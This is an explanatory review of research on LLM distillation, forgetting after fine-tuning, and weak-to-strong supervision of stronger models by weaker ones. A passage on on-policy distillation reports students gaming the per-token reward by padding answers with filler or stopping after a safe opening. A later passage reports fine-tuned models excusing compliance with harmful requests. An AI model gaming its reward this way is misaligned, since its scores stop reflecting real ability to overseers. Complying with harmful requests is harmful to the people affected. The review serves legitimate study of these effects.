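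Li and colleagues conclude that a higher score need not mean new knowledge. But they infer that a teacher lacks new knowledge from its failure to teach, and don't measure its knowledge separately. A larger model that solves more problems must differ from the smaller one in some useful way. The experiment shows only that the larger model's token scores did not transfer that difference.

### Teachers lose accuracy on the student's text

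Benchmark scores measure how well a teacher solves problems from the beginning, but in on-policy distillation it has to judge text that the student has already started, possibly badly. Li and colleagues took student solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's continuations were correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. Such long solutions probably come from hard problems or failed attempts, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly in ordinary answers.

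Their training runs show a similar limit. Students did best when answers were capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, scores levelled off or fell, and training became unstable. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions first became erratic at the ends of answers, and the problem then spread towards the beginning.

In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy in two teachers and tried to reverse it. Before distillation, they used reinforcement learning to train each teacher to finish the student's partial solutions, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on five maths competitions.

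| Teacher | From the question alone | After half of a student's solution | After 90% of it | Student's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 28.9% | 22.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, adapted | 54.4% | 49.9% | 47.7% | 12.5% |
| R1-distilled 7B | 46.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 29.6% |
| R1-distilled 7B, adapted | 49.1% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 29.6% |

The last column applies at every cut, because a student that finishes its own partial solution produces another of its usual answers. Qwen3-4B's lead over its student therefore fell from 48.5 points to less than 10. The adapted teacher solved fewer problems from the beginning, but its student averaged 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for the original teacher's student.

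Li and colleagues had also tried the other teacher-student pair, without success. Here, too, ordinary on-policy distillation barely helped, raising the student's score from 29.6% to 30.2%. The adapted teacher raised it to 33.2%.

Extra reinforcement learning might have improved these teachers even without the student's text, so Zhang and colleagues also trained each teacher on complete problems for the same number of updates. The resulting students scored 32.0% in the first pair and 32.4% in the second. Almost all of the improvement in the first pair therefore came from practice on the student's text. In the second pair, about 2.2 of the 3.0 points came from the extra reinforcement learning alone, which fits Li and colleagues' view that the original teacher had little new to offer.

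Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so differences of around a point could be chance. They also didn't test how well the teachers finish partial solutions of their own, so some of the drop may come from the length or difficulty of the partial solutions rather than from who wrote them.

### SFT first, or reuse of the first samples

If the student's text is too unlike the teacher's, the developer can first bring the student closer with ordinary SFT. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher, because on-policy distillation alone had been unstable for that pair. They first trained the student on about 200,000 of the teacher's answers. This student began on-policy distillation with a much higher overlap ratio than one trained without SFT, learned more steadily and finished with better scores. The comparison student got no extra training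 in place of SFT, so the additional data may explain some of the benefit. Li and colleagues did not try this on the pair with the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the student answers every prompt once before training, and the teacher scores these answers once. Training then reuses the same answers, recalculating the student's log-probabilities as the student changes. Under Song and Zheng's strict definition, the data is off-policy after the first update.

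They compared this with standard on-policy distillation on 17 teacher–student pairs, using an overlap ratio based on the top 64 tokens. In the nine pairs with an initial overlap below 65%, reusing the first answers was better by 1.5 to 7.6 points, averaged over training. In the other eight pairs, where overlap was at least 69%, the methods differed by at most 1.4 points. All nine low-overlap pairs had Qwen3 students, so something particular to those models may explain part of the pattern.

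The next table shows three pairs in more detail, with accuracy averaged over four maths competitions.

| Student and teacher | Initial overlap | Student before training | Standard on-policy distillation | Reused first answers | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 9.0% | 26.2% | 39.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B | 62.5% | 18.3% | 44.9% | 57.4% | 62.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 and a maths specialist based on it | 89.3% | 67.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

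Even standard on-policy distillation brought large gains in the first two pairs, so a student can still learn despite low overlap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it learns less because its new answers grow longer during training, get stuck in loops of self-correction and drift away from anything the teacher would write. The first answers are shorter but still cover the whole solution.

Answer length seems to explain much of the difference. In the table, standard distillation allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and the second pair's student scored 12.5 points lower with it than with reused answers. When both methods were limited to 4,000 tokens, the final difference was 4.2 points. But cutting off the later parts of the reused answers made results worse, even when the researchers added answers to keep the total amount of text the same. The student evidently needs feedback on every stage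 of a solution.

When Zhao and colleagues replaced the students' answers with the teacher's solutions and changed nothing else, the students did worse. Training on the students' own text therefore helped even when that text was out of date.

Their results on SFT seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues. In two pairs, SFT on the teacher's answers raised the overlap ratio by less than one point, and students that then trained on reused answers did worse than students that skipped SFT. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues used a base model, while these students were already instruction-tuned. A base model may need the teacher's examples before it can write solutions worth correcting. Consistent with this, when Zhao and colleagues used a base model, reusing first answers did worse than standard distillation.

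The two groups also disagree about how long a better start helps. In Zhao and colleagues' low-overlap pairs, standard on-policy distillation ended at about the same level whichever version of the student it started from. Li and colleagues found that the advantage from SFT persisted throughout training.

### Whether the teacher's scores favour correct answers

A teacher could also be a poor guide because its scores have little to do with which answers are right. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks this with a measure called informativeness, which is the average reward per token on the student's correct answers minus the average on its wrong ones. If informativeness is negative, training favours wrong answers over correct ones.

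They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers. The strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, had negative informativeness throughout, and they report that its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with similar training, whose informativeness started negative but later became positive. However, in their main results for what appears to be the same setup, the strongest teacher's student scored 13.5% on AIME 2025 and averaged 28.1% over seven tests, against 28.6% for the smaller teacher's student. It is therefore unclear how poorly the strongest teacher worked.

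Training can also fail even when the teacher usually scores correct answers above wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' failed run, the teacher gave a correct answer a higher average score than a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the teacher in the successful run. They suspect that the failed teacher's corrections at different tokens conflicted and partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

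In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) remove answers for which the teacher's score and the answer key disagree, meaning correct answers with a negative average reward and wrong answers with a positive one. On seven maths tests, this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's average score from 40.7% to 45.9% and an 8-billion-parameter student's from 44.3% to 49.4%.

The gain doesn't prove that the removed scores were misleading, because the filter uses information about which answers are correct, which standard on-policy distillation lacks. A negative reward on a correct answer is also weak evidence of bad guidance. On the student's own samples, total rewards average to minus the reverse KL, so they tend to be negative even with an excellent teacher.

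Students can also raise their average reward without reasoning any better. Suppose a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a total reward of −200, an average of −0.2 per token. If the student adds 9,000 filler tokens with zero reward, the average rises to −0.02. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of failure in training, where answers grew to the maximum length and accuracy fell while the average reward rose. In other runs, the student learned to write a safe opening and stop. Limiting the size of each token's reward reduced these problems.

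### What the student's own text cannot supply

On-policy sampling trains the student in the situations it reaches, a remedy for compounding errors introduced by DAgger. But it does not ensure that the student ever writes the better continuation there. *Mismatch Matters* measured this with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. Among tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected, the student's median probability was about 0.0002. Of these tokens, 95.5% had less than a 1% chance of appearing in any of the student's four attempts.

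In that experiment, the student's average on nine maths tests stayed at 6.9% after standard on-policy distillation. The researchers then kept the student's prefixes but trained it directly on the teacher's most probable tokens at each position, which raised the average to 18.3%. Since the prefixes still came from the student, the improvement must have come from showing it tokens it would hardly ever have tried.

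Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that training only on tokens both models ranked highly worked almost as well as training on all of the student's top tokens. The two results are compatible because Li's student and teacher were already closely matched, and because Li used reverse KL, which can teach little about tokens the student rarely produces.

On-policy distillation can make a capable student worse if its habits are incompatible with the teacher's. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) reports that the standard method substantially lowered the mathematics, programming and science scores of Gemma4-E4B-it, an already strong small model.

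Whether on-policy distillation gives a student new abilities is less certain. Wang and colleagues counted how many problems a model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Distilled models did clearly better than the base model with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the base model had nearly caught up by 1,024. This suggests that distillation mostly increased the frequency of solutions the base model could already produce. With so many attempts, though, some of the base model's successes may be lucky guesses, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* found that on-policy distillation increased the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, but this doesn't show whether the gain would remain with many more.

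Facts are harder to teach with on-policy distillation than reasoning is. If a student has to guess what a company's internal documents say, the teacher's scores can show that each guess is unlikely without revealing the right name or figure. Thinking Machines therefore taught its model the company's documents with SFT, then used on-policy distillation to restore its ability to follow instructions.

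## What training on outside text does to a model's other abilities

Further training can damage an ability that a model already had, as SFT did to instruction following in Thinking Machines' model. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or forgetting for short, and it is a different failure from shallow imitation. A student can also gain a skill that works only on tasks very similar to those in training, and researchers disagree about how often SFT causes this.

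### What a model lost by learning company documents

Thinking Machines started from Qwen3-8B, which Qwen's developers had already trained as an assistant. The company tested the model with questions about the documents and with IFEval, a public test of instruction following. In some runs, it mixed the documents with chat prompts and Qwen3-8B's own answers to them.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
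|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After SFT on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed version after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data prevented most of the damage, but no proportion of it kept the score at its original level. Training with LoRA, which limits how the weights can change, taught the model less and still caused forgetting.

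In the last row, the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher and the prompts were ordinary chat. This stage included no company documents, so the rise from 36% to 41% can't come from learning new facts. The model probably already had the facts it needed and became better at using them to answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on outside text seems to do the most damage to skills that a model learned late in its training. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four assistant models on news-style or biomedical documents. Instruction following, mathematics and programming fell the most, while general knowledge and some other kinds of reasoning barely changed. The more a skill had improved between the pretrained model and the finished assistant, the more SFT reduced it (correlation of about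 0.9). They conclude that SFT pushes an assistant back towards its pretrained behaviour. They used only seven tests of general ability, so the exact correlation is uncertain, but the explanation is plausible for raw documents, which look more like pretraining text than like chat.

### Forgetting and the distance a model moves

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. The SFT targets in mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1 and those in chemistry from GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them all on benchmarks of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge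 and programming.

At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than those trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed during training. The SFT models lost more of their earlier ability as they improved on the new task, most sharply in mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off after SFT on the chemistry questions.

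Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence measures how far training moved the model, not how far the targets were from the model's own outputs, but SFT on distant targets tends to move a model further.

They examined the relation in a toy task, where they could run hundreds of experiments. They first trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network labelled each digit from 0 to 9, but any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different ways of labelling the digits were perfectly accurate.

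Suppose that, for an even digit, the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. The following targets would all make it perfectly accurate on even digits, but they move it by different amounts:

| Target labels for even digits | KL divergence (trained network to original) |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.83 nats |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.14 nats |
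| Any of the five even labels, equally often | 0.22 nats |

The table computes the divergence with the trained network first because the other order gives infinity when the trained network never picks an odd label. Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting best with the original network first. A curve based on that order explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), compared with 93% for the reverse order and at most 58% for any measure of how far the weights had changed. SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. In the language models, the figure was 71%.

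They then built the SFT data that would move the network least, like the last row of the table, and called it the oracle. A network trained on the oracle's labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results indicate that what a model learns to output matters more than the training algorithm. In language tasks, though, nobody can calculate the oracle directly, because there are too many possible answers.

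Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it starts from the model's own answers. If the network in the example sampled its own labels and discarded the odd digits, the remaining labels would be spread evenly over the five even digits, as in the last row. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of training reaches the closest accurate solution under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't generally meet. They also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference. Training on only the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as it learned, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. Adding wrong answers to fixed outside data did not help.

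### Where the KL relation is weaker

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After SFT on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks.

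However, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. The table shows why for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on either MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or Countdown, a number puzzle. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training.

| Training | MMLU: KL | MMLU: points lost elsewhere | Countdown: KL | Countdown: points lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
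| SFT, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

On both tasks, GRPO had the smallest KL divergence and caused the least forgetting. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting each time. Divergences also can't be compared across tasks, since GRPO on Countdown had more than ten times the divergence of SFT on the model's own MMLU answers but caused far less forgetting. Each divergence comes from only 100 examples, so the small differences may be noise. KL divergence therefore seems good at separating reinforcement learning from SFT, but a developer couldn't rely on it to choose between two SFT datasets.

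Chen and colleagues also simulated training with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Minimising reverse KL, as reinforcement learning does, left the old curve almost unchanged when the new target was near, but began to damage it as the target moved further away. A sufficiently distant target may therefore cause forgetting whichever method the developer uses.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, models stopped solving some problems they had solved earlier, and that training them again on their past successes preserved more of those solutions.

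### Why a model's own text can still do damage

A model can forget even when trained on its own text, so distance is not the only cause of forgetting. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat prompts, then trained it on those answers with SFT. Its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate.

In theory, the updates should cancel out. The average gradient of log p over samples from p is

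Σ p × ∇log p = Σ ∇p = ∇(Σ p) = ∇1 = 0

so with unlimited samples the model would stay where it was. A finite batch is never perfectly balanced. If a model gives two words equal probability, four samples might contain one word three times, and training on them makes that word more likely. Thinking Machines suggests that many such small errors move the model away from its original version, after which its old samples are no longer on-policy. This may not be the whole explanation, because text from the original version should also pull the model back on average.

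Training a model on its own recent answers reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues had models write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and trained them on the correct ones. The models matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which samples new answers at every update.

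Yet fresh samples are not enough if the training signal is unreliable. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has also seen feedback or a solution. With this method, they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Its maths score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end of the last, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9%. GRPO raised the maths score less at first, to 44.7%, but the model finished above its original level in every category. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring every token also reinforces the teacher's formatting habits and mistakes.

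In one study, the largest losses came on tasks moderately different from the training task, while tasks very close to it or very far from it mostly improved. For example, training on mathematics lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. Such a task may be similar enough for the training to affect it but too different to benefit.

Training on outside text can also be fairly safe if the targets come from the model itself. Padmanabhan and colleagues propose a method in which a frozen copy of the model reads the first part of a document and predicts probabilities for each word of the next sentence. The student learns to match those probabilities without seeing the first part, so it has to absorb the information. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary SFT on the documents lowered scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and over 25 in mathematics. The new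 method lowered each score by less than 5 points and taught the model more about the documents. Having the model rephrase the documents before SFT did not help much, so familiar wording alone was not enough.

Another option is to mix old examples into the new data, as Thinking Machines did with chat. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an idealised model with one old behaviour and one new one. There, SFT on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour. If a fraction λ of the examples are old, the trained model gives the old behaviour a probability of λ. Real prompts usually show which behaviour is appropriate, so a real model may keep far more of the old behaviour than λ. Thinking Machines' mixture contained 30% chat and preserved most of the instruction-following score.

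### Whether SFT only memorises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a skill still works when the rules change. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued training with either SFT or RL. In their card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Each prompt stated the current rule.

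| Accuracy under the new rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning still depended on the initial SFT, which taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

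Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, showed that a model can fail a task after fine-tuning and still have the skill. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed the commands, success fell to zero. They then kept the new prompt but had the grader accept the old commands, and a Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still solve them but had learned to ignore the list of commands in the prompt, which never changed in training.

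They fixed this by giving the commands random names in every training example. They also tried replacing bare answers with worked reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

| Training | Original puzzles | Commands renamed A to D | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% |
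| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 76% | 10% |

Varied prompts helped the model follow new instructions, and worked reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. These results are strong evidence that the data caused much of the failure blamed on SFT. They are weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning on the same game. They also used these test scores to choose which version of each model to report.

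Short training can make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long maths solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at maths but gained little in other subjects, and it had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its scores had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 68.9% in instruction following.

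The model's answers became very long early in training, when its scores were lowest, and shortened as its scores recovered. It seems to have learned to write at length before it learned to reason well. A student model with 1.7 billion parameters kept writing long answers, and its scores hardly improved or even fell. Shallow imitation may thus be a stage that only more capable students get past.

These gains are compatible with the findings on forgetting because Ren and colleagues started from base models, which had no assistant training to lose, whereas Shenfeld's and Chen's groups started from finished assistants. Ren's models still became much more likely to answer harmful requests. Removing the long reasoning from the training solutions greatly reduced this effect. After training with the long reasoning, 67% of the model's responses to harmful requests contained excuses for complying,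 such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31% after training without it and 6% before training.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the source and amount of SFT data. They improved Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics with reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the original on the improved model's solutions. On twelve tests outside mathematics, this copy did better than one trained on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a copy trained on a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B did better still. All these copies did worse than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but they were trained on only one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning had used eight. With the same total number of solutions, including wrong ones, SFT matched reinforcement learning, and a mixture with 10% from Qwen3-14B did better. As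 in the Sokoban study, the best data came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

### Telling forgetting from shallow imitation

The simplest check is to compare the student's scores before and after training. If a score falls, the student has lost an ability or stopped showing it. If the score starts low and stays low while the wording changes, the student has probably learned only the form. Both can happen at once, as they did in the small models that did worse on factual questions after being trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly. These models failed to gain ChatGPT's knowledge and also became less able to show their own. When distillation in mathematics makes a student worse at mathematics, as it often did in the capacity-gap experiments, the score alone isn't enough to tell whether one or both of these happened.

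A change in answer format can look like a gain or a loss of ability. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, Hou and colleagues' model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model must often have answered in a form that the grader couldn't parse. The untrained model scored only 9.2%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%, so much of the apparent gain in reasoning may also be a gain in formatting. Because of this risk, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. This suggests that SFT changed more than the format, though a changed representation doesn't prove that an ability is gone.

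A tester can grade the content separately from the format, as the Sokoban researchers did, or try to restore the ability with a better prompt or a little retraining. Chen and colleagues cite work in which both prompting and retraining recovered abilities that models seemed to have forgotten. Quick recovery suggests that the ability was still there, but only if the retraining couldn't have taught it from scratch. Thinking Machines' repair doesn't meet this condition for instruction following, because the teacher had the missing skill and could have taught it again.

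## Weak-to-strong studies: training on targets worse than the model

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher was better than the student, so a student that failed to copy it usually missed something useful. In weak-to-strong studies, researchers instead train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope it won't copy them exactly, since a perfect copy would repeat every mistake. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student is more accurate than its targets. The extra accuracy must come from something other than imitation, such as what the student learned in pretraining.

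### How much a weak supervisor can recover

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a stand-in for people supervising models that know more than they do. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. These weak labels include its mistakes.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
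3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best this model can do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Its PGR was therefore (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

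The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The experiments covered three kinds of task: 22 language datasets, all converted to binary classification; chess puzzles, where the model predicts the best first move; and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
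|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more across small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the chatbot answers |

In their summary of the language results, Burns and colleagues say GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25%, and the confidence loss raised it to nearly 80%.

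The confidence loss adds a term to the training loss that rewards the student for giving its own answer a high probability, even when the weak label disagrees. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the weak label is "no". Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of "yes" towards zero. With the confidence loss, if the student's own answer has three-quarters of the weight, the combined target is 75% "yes", so the probability falls but "yes" remains the more likely answer. This helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

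With a fixed supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap in language but less in chess. Intermediate models helped in chess, much as medium-sized teachers had helped some small image classifiers, but they helped little in language and not at all in reward modelling.

### How readily students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which both give the same answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student has copied some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, they must share at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes.

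The student copied more of the weak model's errors as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. When the researchers used correct labels to choose the best point to stop, PGR rose by 15 points on the language tasks. A developer with only weak labels couldn't do this, but the gain gives a rough idea of how much the copied errors reduced accuracy.

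Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. This resembles the failure of the image classifiers to match teachers of their own size. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors may be hard for pretrained models to fit from limited data.

To test whether this difficulty protects the student, the researchers created supervisors with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. The first kind of supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. For the second kind, the researchers took correct labels and flipped some at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. If 70% of the labels are right and the errors follow no pattern, the most common label for each type of question is still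 the right one, and the student learns that label.

In an extreme version of the experiment, every prompt contained the supervisor's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss, it was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

This is the basis for the paper's main warning, that its experiments may make weak supervision look more effective than it will be with human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, whereas the students here had no particular practice at imitating small models. The results may also be too optimistic because GPT-4's pretraining text probably covered many of the language tasks. The photograph experiment avoids this second problem because its student had learned from images without labels.

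### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student's gain is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the supervisor. They call this disagreement the misfit. With all three quantities measured as average squared differences,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

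Suppose a task has two inputs whose correct values are −2 and 2, and the student can only give answers that are equal and opposite. The supervisor's labels are −1 and 2, so its mean squared error is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The closest the student can get to those labels is −1.5 and 1.5. Its misfit and its error are then both 0.25, which agrees with the formula. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it can't reproduce a mistake on only one of the two inputs. If the labels were −1 and 1, the student would match them perfectly and be no more accurate than the supervisor.

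The proof is geometric. The student learns the function closest to the supervisor's among all those it can represent, and the true function is also in that set. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its functions, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the supervisor to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

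Convexity holds if the developer trains only a final linear layer on fixed representations, but not generally if training changes the whole network. The theorem also assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and has unlimited weak labels. Charikar and colleagues relax these two assumptions, which adds error terms to the result. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to the cross-entropy loss used in classification.

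Burns and colleagues, by contrast, expect unlimited weak labels to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The two claims are compatible because they describe different students. Charikar's student can't represent the supervisor's errors however long it trains, while a large network that changes all its weights probably can represent most of them. Limited training protects such a network from copying those errors, and the protection may disappear with more training. Outside the theorem's conditions, a large misfit also doesn't guarantee a gain, since a student that has learned badly will disagree with its supervisor too.

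### Supervisors that know different things

Misfit is known only after training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to predict the gain beforehand from how similar the two models are. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

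Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues apply the same principle to the models' full probabilities instead of single answers.

They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks. The less similar a supervisor and its student were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy explain part of this, and controlling for them weakened the correlation to −0.35. The remaining relation is modest and doesn't prove that dissimilarity causes the gain.

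| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The PGR calculated from these averages is 46%. However, the supervisor had already trained on the task, so its labels were more accurate than the untrained student's answers, though still worse than what the student was capable of. Part of the gain may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher.

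Goel and colleagues tried to separate improvement that comes from the student's own knowledge from improvement that comes from the supervisor's. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on correct labels got right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time, which must come from its own knowledge. On questions where only the supervisor was right, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of these successes may have another cause, since a second run on correct labels would probably also get some of the first run's mistakes right.

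They also compared 130 public models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. If similarity does reduce the gain, supervising one model with another may help less as both improve.

### Systematic errors

Human errors are rarely random. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study supervisors that rely on misleading cues. A standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by the background, because its training photos mostly showed cows in pastures and camels in deserts.

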